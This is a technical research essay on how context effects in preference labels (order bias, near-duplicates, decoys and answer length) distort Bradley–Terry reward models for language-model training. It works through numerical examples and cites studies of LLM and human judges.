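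Raising the temperature shrinks the difference between the options along with the order bias, so a higher temperature isn't always better. For small gaps and balanced orders, the most informative temperature is the one at which the judge picks the favored position about 92% of the time when the options are equal. A judge with a stronger order bias therefore needs a higher temperature. The temperature was too low when Claude 3 Haiku compared résumés in the two lower tiers. Even at temperature 1, it chose the second résumé at least 99% of the time, and each résumé won exactly half of the 600 comparisons. We can't infer much from that even split about whether the model was indifferent, because at 99%, detecting a small gap takes about 25 times as many labels as with an unbiased judge.

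Developers who can read the judge's probabilities don't need to sample its verdicts. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had Llama 3.1 8B judge pairs in both orders, choosing between the first answer, the second and a tie. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, where a tie counts as half a point. Averaging the probabilities over both orders before picking a verdict gave 73.1%. The two methods can differ in accuracy only where the verdicts disagree between orders, so the 16-point gain comes from pairs where position had seemed to decide the verdict. GPT-4o, a stronger judge with less order bias, gained less than a point from a similar change.

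These methods assume that a judge's probabilities reflect how much better one answer is than the other. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may not produce usable probabilities when forced to choose between two options. If so, raising the temperature would add randomness without revealing a preference.

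*Utility Engineering* (2025) instead interprets picking the same position in both orders as a model's way of expressing indifference. In support, it reports that scores fitted to choices averaged over both orders predict held-out choices markedly better than scores fitted to choices in a single order. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100%. The tests at temperature 1 are evidence against complete indifference, but most of the preferences they uncovered were slight. The better predictions from averaging don't establish indifference, because a 50–50 label is closer to a true 55–45 preference than a 100–0 label is.

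### When both answers share the bias

The effect on the reward model depends on whether a pair's order bias is the same in both orders. If it is the same, with value b_ij, order only adds noise within each pair, as it does when b is constant, but the flattening factor near a tie differs from pair to pair.

In GPT-4o-mini's color choices, b is 3.9 in the best tier, where a true gap of 1 becomes a fitted gap of 0.09. In the third tier, b is −0.8 and the same true gap becomes 0.87. A reward model trained on such choices would give excellent answers nearly equal scores, but would clearly separate mediocre answers that differ by the same amount.

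This can make the learned reward rank features in the wrong order. Suppose careful sourcing is worth 1 and appears mostly in comparisons between excellent answers, while tidy formatting is worth 0.5 and appears mostly in comparisons between mediocre ones. At the biases above, the fit gives sourcing 0.09 and formatting 0.43. A reward model that applies these values to all answers will prefer a tidy answer to a well-sourced one, even though the better answer was more likely to win in every comparison. How often this happens in real data depends on how closely a feature's presence tracks the quality of the answers being compared, and on whether judges also compare the two features directly.

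Much of the other evidence that noise in preference labels varies from pair to pair is indirect. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position matters most when answers are close in quality, but this would be true even if b were constant. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their judges' tendency to favor the first answer was more than three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness. This could mean that b depends on the criterion, or only that answers differ less in relevance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini looked nearly balanced overall, with the first answer winning most judgments on 17 of 29 questions, but its choices leaned significantly toward one position on 24 of the 29. Some of these leans may reflect a better answer in that position.

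Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, looked for label errors of every kind in five common datasets using Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. They argue that errors are more common for complex or ambiguous prompts, so a single error rate describes a whole dataset poorly. The figures compare datasets rather than individual pairs, and a rate near 48% may mean that the tool could not predict people's choices rather than that half of the choices were mistakes.

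### When the bias belongs to one answer

Some answers may gain more than others from coming first. An answer that opens with a strong summary, for instance, might set the standard for the next one, while an answer that builds up slowly might gain nothing. Let b_i be the log-odds answer i gains from coming first. The log-odds that i beats j are then Δ + b_i when i comes first and Δ − b_j when j does. Averaged over the two orders, they are

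Δ + (b_i − b_j)/2.

Randomizing the order cancels only the part of the bias that the answers share. About half of the difference between their gains from coming first remains, favoring the answer that gains more. For example, if the answers are equally good, b_i is 1 and b_j is 0, then i wins 73.1% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 61.6% overall. The fitted gap is 0.47 rather than 0.5 because averaging probabilities shrinks it slightly.

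The two answers win equally often when Δ = −(b_i − b_j)/2, because their log-odds in the two orders are then equal and opposite. If b_i exceeds b_j by 1, for example, answer j has to be better by 0.5 to win half the time. A large shared bias can hide this shift without removing it. If b_i is 5 and b_j is 3, two equally good answers split almost evenly, 52 to 48, but j still has to be better by 1 to win half the time. When the judge is deterministic and b_i is 1 and b_j is 0, answer i wins in both orders if it is better at all, while j wins in both only if it is better by more than 1.

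The color and résumé data can't show whether this happens, because Yin and colleagues measured order effects only within tiers. They also compared options from neighboring tiers, but only to confirm that the models chose the higher tier more often, and they didn't break those results down by order. They therefore measured the bias when both options were excellent or both were poor, but not when one was excellent and the other was poor.

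Several different rules would fit the same data. GPT-4o-mini's bias toward the first option is +3.9 for the best colors and −1.3 for the worst. If the quality of the first option sets the bias, an excellent color paired with a poor one gains 3.9 from coming first, while the poor one loses 1.3 from coming first. Averaging over the two orders then leaves the excellent color with an advantage of (3.9 + 1.3)/2 = 2.6 on top of its quality. If the quality of the second option sets the bias, the excellent color has a disadvantage of 2.6 instead. If the average quality of the two sets it, there is no shift.

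Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model may compare each option with a baseline learned in training, then inflate options above the baseline and penalize those below it, which would fit the last rule. One way to formalize this is to let m be the baseline and give the first option's distance from it a weight v, larger than the second option's weight w. The log-odds that i beats j are then v(r_i − m) − w(r_j − m) when i comes first and w(r_i − m) − v(r_j − m) when j does. Between two equal options, the first wins more often if both are above the baseline and less often if both are below it, as in the table. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders gives (v + w)/2 times the true gap, so the baseline drops out and the better option stays ahead. A bias that changes with quality can therefore still be noise, but one that changes with a feature unrelated to quality can bias the learned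 reward.

The same study has a possible example of this. The researchers also compared résumés with a woman's name against résumés with a man's, giving each name both résumés in turn. In the second-highest tier, GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate 40.6% of the time when that candidate had a woman's name and 6.2% when it had a man's. One explanation is that a woman's name adds 1.17 to the log-odds of being chosen in either position, while coming first subtracts 1.55 for any candidate. Another is that the name has no effect by itself, but coming first subtracts only 0.38 for a woman and 2.72 for a man. Both explanations predict the same choices. Under either one, women still win 67% of the comparisons after the order is balanced, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons would score a woman's name 0.72 higher than a man's.

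### Whether averaging over orders is enough

Yin and colleagues argue that randomizing or averaging over orders does not fully eliminate order effects. They write that randomizing only changes which option benefits, and that averaging often gives all options equal scores when the bias is strong. They are concerned with decisions such as hiring, where a random order doesn't help the applicant it puts at a disadvantage. They are right about single decisions, but for training a reward model, their argument overstates the problem in one way and understates it in another.

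A reward model can still learn a weak preference that a deterministic judge's first-answer preference hides in otherwise equal pairs, because it learns from many pairs, and differences between the answers can have some of the same effect as a higher temperature. Suppose a deterministic judge has b = 1 and a feature is worth 0.1. In a pair that is otherwise equal, the feature never changes the verdict. But if the answers also differ in other ways, some pairs are close enough for the feature to change it. If these other differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the answer with the feature wins 52.4% of the time over balanced orders, compared with 54.0% for an unbiased judge. With b = 3, the figure is 50.04%, and the feature is lost for practical purposes. Varying the wording of the prompt might have a similar effect. A press release from Columbia Business School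 (2025) describes research by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which combining results from differently worded prompts canceled the models' preference for the first option, but this alone doesn't show that the combined results recover weak preferences.

Modeling the order effect directly avoids the flattening. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) add an order term for each judge to the Bradley–Terry log-odds, so that the fitted scores estimate the judge's preferences without the order effect. They show that this can separate the order effect from the scores if, for example, some pairs appear in both orders and the comparisons connect all the answers. On three benchmarks with five order-sensitive judges, they swapped the usual order in only 5% of comparisons. A fit that ignored order became much less accurate at predicting human choices, while the fit with order terms remained stable.

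But the argument also leaves out the shift of (b_i − b_j)/2, which remains after averaging. An order term for each judge doesn't remove it either, because the term is the same for every pair. Cai and colleagues note that bias terms without such restrictions can become indistinguishable from the answers' scores, which is the problem with the mixed-gender résumés. Repeated swaps can show that one answer gains more than another from coming first, but deciding which answer is better requires evidence from outside the comparisons.

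## Near-copies and decoys among the answers shown

Judges also respond to how similar the answers are to one another. When they see only two answers, a close similarity makes the votes more one-sided than the scores predict. When they see three or more, an answer that hardly anyone picks can change which of the others wins. This effect carries over to a reward model when developers split one judgment of several answers into pairs, because the pairs no longer show which other answers the judge saw.

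### Two models from the same family

If each model has one Bradley–Terry score, its record against other models fixes how often it should beat any given rival. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes between 129 models. They gave each kind of related pair its own multiplier k, so that

log-odds that i beats j = k(r_i − r_j),

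and set k to 1 for unrelated models. With ties left out, k was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. The 95% interval for versions runs from 1.20 to 1.76, partly because only 17 such pairs had enough votes. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%.

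The proposed explanation is that similar answers share their quirks. As in Sun and colleagues' account of temperature, suppose a voter adds a random amount to each answer's score and picks the larger total. Let s be the standard deviation of the random amounts and ρ the correlation between them. The difference between the two totals then has mean r_i − r_j and standard deviation s√(2(1 − ρ)). If both answers have the same chatty tone, a voter who dislikes chattiness marks both down, and the dislike cancels. The higher the correlation, the less randomness is left to hide the score gap. Dividing the spread for unrelated pairs, whose correlation is ρ₀, by the spread for related pairs gives

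k = √((1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ)).

If unrelated answers share no quirks (ρ₀ = 0), the three multipliers imply correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. The true correlations are probably higher, because unrelated models also learn from similar text. With ρ₀ = 0.3, the multipliers imply 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44. All these values are approximate, because the formula assumes normal noise and the multipliers come from a logistic fit. Xing's attention model predicts the opposite, that near-copies should get less decisive votes, because judges miss differences that are hard to notice.

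The effect held up in most checks, though its size depends on how ties are counted. Versions of one model tie in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models, and counting a tie as half a win for each side lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Launch timing doesn't seem to be the cause. Arena shows new models very often after launch, frequently against their predecessors, but dropping every model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. A later release with 135,634 votes on newer models gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. In those votes, but not in the older ones, the similarity of the answers' wording accounted for nearly everything that family membership predicted.

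Multiplying a score gap by a positive number changes its size but not its sign, so the better sibling still wins most of the votes. Here the effect makes votes between related models more decisive, the opposite of flattening, and votes between unrelated models are noisier by comparison. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, no model moved more than three places on the leaderboard and no siblings swapped order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the corrected pairs had little influence on the ranking.

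A dataset that links answers through a common opponent is more vulnerable, for the same reason that uneven comparisons made answers more vulnerable to order bias. Suppose X is 0.5 better than its sibling R, and Z, from another lab, is 0.6 better than R. If judges compare X and Z only with R, a multiplier of 1.37 on the sibling comparison raises X's measured lead over R to 0.69, which wrongly ranks X above Z.

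Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that reward models could face the same problem, since their training pairs may mix two samples from one model with answers from different models. The problem need not carry over, because Arena scores a model over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. They tested the idea on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries and call the test inconclusive. Two samples from the same model got a multiplier of 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24), but the training part of the data alone gave 1.02, and the multiplier fell as the two summaries became more alike in meaning, the opposite of the Arena pattern.

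### What a third answer does to the other two

The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to a menu is

P(the judge picks i) = e^(r_i) / (the sum of e^(r_j) over every answer j on the menu).

The ratio of two answers' probabilities is e^(r_i − r_j), whatever else is on the menu. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why it often fails, using a system that guesses a person's favorite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each win half of the time. Add "feline" to the menu, and the formula gives each of the three words a third. In reality, half would still pick "dog", and "cat" and "feline" would split the rest. The similarity effect occurs when a new answer takes votes mainly from the one it resembles.

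A clearly worse answer can have the opposite effect. In 1982 the consumer researchers Huber, Payne and Puto added a decoy to a choice between two products. A decoy is worse than one product (the target) in every respect, but worse than the other (the competitor) in only some. The decoy drew people to the target, so the finding is called the attraction effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines it as a reversal, in which the target loses the two-way choice but wins once the decoy is added. Experiments usually test only whether the target's share of the choices rises.

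Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the effect by having them act as recruiters. For a nursing job, the target had 3 years' experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the competitor had 6 and 3. The prompt said that both skills mattered equally. The decoy had 2 and 5, worse than the target in both skills but better than the competitor in patient care. Valkanova and Yordanov presented the candidates in every order, with and without the decoy, for this job and five others. The decoy raised the target's chance of being hired in every case except GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, and the effect was larger on average for GPT-4.

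The researchers then tried every combination of qualifications for the decoy. A decoy dominated by only one candidate helped that candidate, while one worse than both had little influence. When both qualifications were measured in years of experience, the effect was strongest if the decoy was strictly worse than the target. When one qualification was a degree, the effect was strongest if the decoy had the same degree as the target, and matching the degrees also produced an effect for the mechanical engineer job. GPT-4 also favored a target that sat between two extremes, a pattern known as the compromise effect. A detailed warning about decoys, with an example and advice on avoiding the bias, made no significant difference overall, though it reduced or reversed the decoy effect for some jobs and slightly increased it for others.

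Older models gave mixed results. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had models choose between products that differed in price and quality, and measured how much a decoy changed the target's share when the target was the expensive product and when it was the cheap one. With a decoy present, Mistral-Instruct picked an expensive target 24 points more often but a cheap one 3 points less often. For Flan-T5 the changes were −18 and +20 points. An attraction effect should make both numbers positive. Flan-T5's results look more like a shift toward cheap products whenever the menu has three items, whichever product the decoy supports.

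### Newer models mostly show the similarity effect

More recent experiments have found that near-copies take votes from the options they resemble. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability to each option on a list. Jev had to label short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank. For each text, the researchers took the right label and the strongest wrong one, added a third label, and measured how the log-odds between the first two changed.

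Every added label changed the log-odds, typically by 0.20 to 0.52 after removing the randomness between repeated calls. Even a label from an unrelated field, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, moved them by 0.20 or more. A label similar to the wrong answer moved them 0.10 toward the right one, whereas an attraction effect would have moved them toward the wrong one. A paraphrase of the wrong answer moved them by 0.37, about half of the ln 2 = 0.69 we would expect if two wordings of the same answer, such as "cat" and "feline", split its votes evenly. These changes were larger when the similar label came first on the list, so order and menu effects can compound. The study doesn't contradict the hiring results, because the added labels were chosen for their similarity and were not designed to be worse than a rival in every respect.

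Bakshi and colleagues ran a test closer to preference labeling. Four language models from different labs, including Claude Haiku 5.5, picked the best of three anonymous answers to each of 200 real user prompts. In some sets, two answers came from sibling models and the third from an outsider. In others, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one sibling. Including the second sibling raised the outsider's odds against the first by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16), which would turn an even contest into 52.5% against 47.5%.

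That figure pools the choices over all prompts. Siblings tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, which can produce a similarity effect in the pooled odds even if every choice obeys IIA. Within prompts, the average shift was 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, though two of the four judges showed a clear shift of 0.12. A reward model scores answers given the prompt, so the within-prompt average is more relevant, and it is compatible with no effect.

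Human data show an effect in the same direction, but it is less certain. In PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, showing a second version of a model raised the outsider's odds by 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. The effect was clear only for Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, where it was 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69).

The two effects work in opposite directions, so knowing that two of the answers shown are similar is not enough to predict which answer benefits. If the similar answers are about equally good, the answer that differs from them should gain, but if one is a worse copy of the other, the better copy may gain.

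### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Ranking several answers at once produces many labels from one judgment. Wang and colleagues used a prompt that asks a language model to rank seven answers from best to worst. A full ranking of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking seven answers gives 21 labels. If the judge only picks a favorite, developers can record that the favorite beat each of the others, which gives six labels.

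Splitting a choice in this way loses nothing if IIA holds. Among the choices that went to either i or j, the share that went to i is e^(r_i)/(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)), which equals σ(r_i − r_j), the Bradley–Terry probability. If IIA fails, the label between i and j depends on the other answers shown, which the training record for that pair leaves out. The 21 labels also share any mistake the judge made about a single answer, so they carry less information than 21 separate comparisons.

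The damage a decoy does depends on which answer it tends to help. If two answers are equally good and a decoy adds 0.8 to the log-odds of the answer it resembles, the first answer wins 69% of the time when the decoy resembles it and 31% of the time when the decoy resembles the second. If both cases are equally common, the pooled preference probability is 50%, so the decoy is noise. If the answers instead differed by 1 in log-odds, the same mix of decoys would shrink the fitted gap to 0.87.

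Now let the decoy support the first answer in 80% of the menus. That answer wins

0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 31% = 61.4%

of the comparisons, and the fit gives it a lead of 0.46 over an equally good rival. The rival would have to be better by about 0.51 to break even.

An effect of 0.8 is large compared with most of the measurements above but not implausible, since the 24-point increase for Mistral-Instruct would be an effect of about 1.0 if it ran from 38% to 62%. Decoys also have to be common to have much effect. If only one menu in ten has a decoy, and it always helps the same answer, that answer wins 51.9% of the time and the shift is 0.08.

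### How decoys become systematic

Some ways of building a dataset would consistently favor the same answers. A developer who wants examples of bad writing might take a good answer, insert errors, and put both versions in a menu with a rival from another model. The damaged copy is then a decoy for the original in every menu. If the originals always come from the same model, that model's style gets extra reward unrelated to its quality. Valkanova and Yordanov describe the same situation in hiring, where an outdated CV left in the database can act as a decoy for the candidate's current one, and a candidate could deliberately submit a weaker CV for the same benefit.

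Drawing several samples from one model can raise or lower their scores. If three samples are about equally good, they split the votes of people who like that model's style, and the single answer from another model gains. If one of the three is clearly the best, the other two may act as its decoys. Xu and colleagues note that larger menus are common in software that drafts replies for customer service agents. The agent sends one draft, and the developers can use that choice as training data. If all the drafts come from one model, they are near-copies of each other.

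Choosing the menus at random helps, but it doesn't make the effects cancel exactly. PRISM's opening prompts went to as many as four models drawn at random from 21. Bakshi and colleagues classified 14 of the 210 possible pairs of models as related. A model with a weaker sibling in the pool will sometimes benefit from appearing beside it, but the weakest model in a family never gets that help. The resulting shift would be small, though. In a menu of four that contains a given model and a given rival, the chance that the model's sibling is also present is 2 in 19. Even a decoy worth 0.8 would raise the model's win rate against an equal rival only to 52%.

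### When a favorite among several reverses the ranking

Xu and colleagues argue that a reward model fitted to choices from larger menus can learn the opposite of what most people want. In their thought experiment, 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. Every menu has two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. People choose each majority answer 30% of the time and the minority answer 40% of the time, so the fitted model scores the minority answer higher by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. If the menu had only one answer of each kind, people would choose the majority answer 60% of the time, and the model would score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

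The problem grows as the language model improves. Under the menu formula, two kinds of answer with the same score each win in proportion to the number of places they hold on the menu. The fit therefore gives the higher score to whichever kind wins more often than that. In a pair with one answer of each kind, the places are split evenly, so the majority's kind gets the higher score. But if the base policy writes the majority's kind 80% of the time and menus have four answers, that kind holds 66% of the places on average in menus containing both kinds. If it wins only 60% of the choices, it gets the lower score. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the optimized language model then almost always produces the answers that fewer people like. The same holds for DPO.

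They also tried this with real text, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", to which GPT-3.5 tended to give shorter answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When each menu had one answer from each model, the trained reward model matched about 70% of the choices in the test set. When menus had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it matched fewer than 50% and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. This is expected, because GPT-4's answers were chosen about 70% of the time but made up 75% of the answers shown.

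Xu and colleagues add that the flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairwise data, and suggest that converting a choice from a larger menu into several pairwise choices might be more robust. Whether it helps depends on what the judge reported. These are the results for the thought experiment above:

| What judges report | How often a majority-kind answer beats the minority-kind one | Fitted lead of the majority's kind |
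|---|---|---|
| The better of two, one of each kind | 60% | +0.41 |
| The favorite of three, fitted as one choice | not a pairwise label | −0.29 |
| The favorite of three, split into pairs | 43% | −0.29 |
| A full ranking of three, split into pairs | 60% | +0.41 |

Converting each choice of a favorite into pairwise comparisons doesn't change the result, because each of the two answers of the kind the majority prefers still has 30 wins to the third answer's 40. Collecting full rankings fixes the fit, because people who prefer that kind rank both of those answers above the third, and the ranking also records that their second choice beat the third answer. This fixes only vote-splitting, since a decoy that changes how judges rank the other two answers would still affect a full ranking.

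Real judges may not closely resemble those in the thought experiment, where a second answer of the same kind doubles the rival's odds against the first, a change of ln 2 = 0.69 in log-odds. Bakshi and colleagues measured a change of 0.10 for answers from sibling models, or 0.03 within prompts. Changes this small can reverse the order of two answers only if they were already about equally good. Several drafts from one model may be much closer to paraphrases, for which Jev's shift was 0.37, so the concern is more serious when the answers shown are drafts of that kind. The simulated annotators in the Oppenheimer experiment also had only two instructions, which built a sharp division into their preferences.

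### Alternatives to one score per answer

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates in the dataset even when judges never see more than two answers at once, because it ranks answers by Borda count, or average win rate. In the earlier example with answers a, b and c, b outscored a because its average win rate was 65%, against 60% for a. Suppose the dataset gains two copies of b, which tie with b and do as well as b against the others. The average for a stays at 60%, while b's falls to (40 + 50 + 50 + 90)/4 = 57.5%. Now a scores higher, although no judge has changed any preference.

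Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight in the fit to answers that resemble many others. They prove that a near-duplicate then barely changes the learned reward, and in a test with language models as annotators, adding copies changed their reward model much less than the standard one. The method depends on a good measure of similarity between answers, and it cannot correct a label that a decoy has already changed.

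*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) trains the language model toward a maximal lottery instead of using a single score. A maximal lottery is a mix of answers that no other answer beats on average in head-to-head votes. In the paper's simulation, standard RLHF chose the majority's favorite, B, when B and R were the only answers, but switched almost entirely to R after a third answer, G, was added to the dataset. The maximal lottery gave B a probability close to 1 in both cases. This method guards against distortion in how votes are combined, but it assumes that the votes themselves don't depend on which other answers are shown.

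Another option is to keep the larger menus and fit a model that allows for resemblance. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) let the values that judges assign to answers be correlated, as in the explanation for the Arena votes. They prove that no number of pairwise labels can reveal these correlations. For instance, if all answers are equally good on average, every pair splits 50–50 whether or not two of them are near-copies. Choices of the best of three do reveal the correlations, because near-copies split votes between them. Since pairwise labels can't reveal the correlations, the Arena analysis had to use model families and wording to decide which pairs might be special.

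Even this richer model can't represent a strong attraction effect. It assumes that each judge picks the answer they value most, so adding an answer can only take votes away from the others. In the hiring experiments, the decoy increased the target's votes. For such decoys, developers have to rely on how they choose the menus, or on a method that never shows answers together. Rajput and colleagues avoided showing labels together by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each one. The influence of the other labels almost disappeared, but Jev picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often.

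## Being longer than the other answer

Two answers to the same question rarely have the same length, and both people and language models pick the longer one more often than not. The other answer's length is therefore part of the context of each judgment. Developers can randomize the order of two answers and choose which answers to show together, but they can't randomize which of the two is longer. The effect always favors the longer answer, so it doesn't average out, and the reward model learns to reward length itself.

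### A preference that grows with the difference

Suppose a judge's log-odds rise by γ for every extra word, so that

log-odds that i beats j = r_i − r_j + γ(ℓ_i − ℓ_j),

where ℓ is an answer's length in words. *Skewed Score* (2025), a statistical framework for checking automated graders, models length bias in this way, with a separate γ for each grader. The last term depends on both answers, so it looks like a context effect. But a difference between two lengths splits into one part for each answer, and regrouping the terms gives

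(r_i + γℓ_i) − (r_j + γℓ_j).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with r + γℓ in place of r, so length acts like the bonus s_i described earlier. With γ = 0.0025, a 500-word answer gets a score 1.0 higher than an equally good 100-word answer, and the judge prefers it 73% of the time.

As with any such bonus, the fit is exact, so no check of fit can reveal the problem. The reward model predicts the same judge's verdicts on new pairs as well as any model could. Leaving out length as a separate input doesn't help, because the model can infer it from the full text of the answer.

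### A fixed bonus for the longer answer

A judge might instead respond only to which answer is longer, adding a fixed γ to the longer answer's log-odds whether the gap is ten words or 400. This effect can't be separated into a contribution from each answer. A 300-word answer gains γ against a 200-word answer and loses γ against a 400-word one, but the reward model has to give it a single score.

To find that score, suppose all answers are equally good and judges compare each one with rivals drawn at random from the same pool. Let F(ℓ) be the share of the pool that is shorter than ℓ words. An answer of length ℓ is the longer one in a share F of its comparisons and the shorter one in the rest, so its average context effect is

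γF − γ(1 − F) = γ(2F − 1).

Near a tie, the logistic curve has a slope of ¼, so the answer's average win rate is about ½ + ¼γ(2F − 1). The Bradley–Terry fit has to reproduce this average. It predicts a win rate of about ½ + s/4 for an answer whose score is s above the pool's average, which gives

s ≈ γ(2F(ℓ) − 1).

The fitted bonus again depends only on the answer's own length, not the rival's, because an answer's own length determines how often it gets the bonus. An answer of median length gains γ as often as it loses γ, so its fitted bonus is zero. The longest answer in the pool gains γ in every comparison, so its fitted bonus is about γ, and the shortest answer's is about −γ.

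For example, let γ be 0.5 and let lengths be spread evenly from 100 to 500 words. The fitted bonus is then (ℓ − 300)/400, which runs from −0.5 to +0.5 and grows by 0.0025 per word. This is the same slope as for the judge in the previous example, so two quite different judges produce almost the same reward model. For equally good answers, the longer one wins this often:

| Lengths compared | Judge who adds 0.0025 per word | Judge who adds 0.5 to the longer answer | Bradley–Terry fit to either judge |
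|---|---|---|---|
| 320 and 300 words | 51% | 62% | 51% |
| 500 and 300 words | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 500 and 100 words | 73% | 62% | 73% |
| 1,000 and 300 words (outside the pool) | 85% | 62% | 85% if the trend continues |

The fit describes the first judge correctly everywhere. For the second judge, it is right only when the lengths differ by about 200 words. It overstates the effect of larger differences, so the reward model can get a pair wrong that the biased judge usually gets right. If a 100-word answer is better than a 500-word one by 0.8, the judge prefers the short answer 57% of the time, but the reward model scores the long one about 0.2 higher. The fit understates the effect of smaller differences. If a 300-word answer is better than a 320-word one by 0.3, the judge usually picks the longer answer, but the reward model correctly scores the shorter one higher.

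### How the learned bonus depends on the pool

When a judge adds a fixed bonus to the longer answer, the learned reward for each extra word depends on which answers developers collected. If all answers in the pool had between 250 and 350 words, the fitted bonus would still run from −0.5 to +0.5, but over 100 words instead of 400, so each word would be worth 0.01, four times as much as before. A 300-word answer has a bonus of zero in the original pool, but −0.375 in a pool spread evenly from 200 to 1,000 words. Replacing a terse model's answers with a wordier model's can therefore change how the reward model scores length, even if the judges stay the same.

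The learned length bias also depends on which answers developers pair. Suppose the answers are 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words long, and judges compare only those 100 words apart. Each step adds 0.5 to the fitted reward, so the fit puts the longest answer 2.0 above the shortest and predicts that it wins 88% of the time, though the judge would still pick it only 62% of the time. As with the chains of comparisons under order bias, this error doesn't appear as misfit in the data.

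The data don't determine the bonus for answers longer than any in the pool. By the formula it should level off at γ, because F can't exceed 1. But a reward model has only the texts as input, and in the original pool their scores rise steadily from 100 to 500 words. If it extends this trend linearly, a 1,000-word answer gets a bonus of (1,000 − 300)/400 = 1.75, although no judge ever gave a longer answer more than 0.5. An optimizer could expand a 300-word answer to 1,000 words, make it worse by 1.5, and still raise its reward, but the judge would usually reject the change. For the pool of 250 to 350 words, the same extension gives a bonus of 7.

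A neural network may not extend the trend in a straight line. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small second model to predict a reward model's scores from length alone, and allows the relation to be a curve. If the curve levels off at the longest answers in the pool, the damage is limited, but if it keeps rising, the optimizer can keep raising the reward by lengthening answers.

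### How strongly judges favor length

In Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark, language models picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people picked it in 60.2%. If the answers had been equally good and judges had added a fixed bonus for the longer one, γ would be about 0.6 for the models and 0.4 for the people, close to the value in the example. Ten of the twelve models favored the longer answer more than people did. The models' rate was 6.5 points higher than the people's for naturalness and 1.4 points higher for relevance. In Hindi, where the annotators favored long answers especially often, the models' rate was slightly lower than the people's. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found a similar difference in spoken dialogues, with a length preference of 17.3% for language models and 12.9% for people.

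The evidence on whether the preference grows with the difference in length is mixed. For overall quality, Mikhailov and colleagues' models favored the longer answer no more than people did when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 points more when one answer was at least twice as long. This looks more like a bonus for each extra word than a fixed bonus, although this comparison would not reveal a fixed bonus that people and models shared. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and people preferred the better output 66.9% of the time. A larger length gap did not detectably raise that rate, which fits either a fixed bonus or judges who ignored length.

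Part of the preference for longer answers appears even when the judge isn't choosing between two answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied language models that evaluated medical answers. It compared answers to the same question under the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. On one dataset, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better and scored 0.59 higher on a rubric of set criteria.

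Comparison may still make the problem worse. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on pairs in which one answer followed the instruction and the other only looked better. GPT-4o-mini identified the right answer 78% of the time when it scored the two separately and 68% when it compared them directly. The figures were 52% and 36% for GPT-3.5, and 88% and 86% for GPT-4o. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts from direct comparisons, the model correctly described the flaws of the answer it then chose. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, direct comparison was more accurate. The misleading answers were attractive for several reasons besides length, so the study doesn't show how much of the length preference comes from seeing two answers together.

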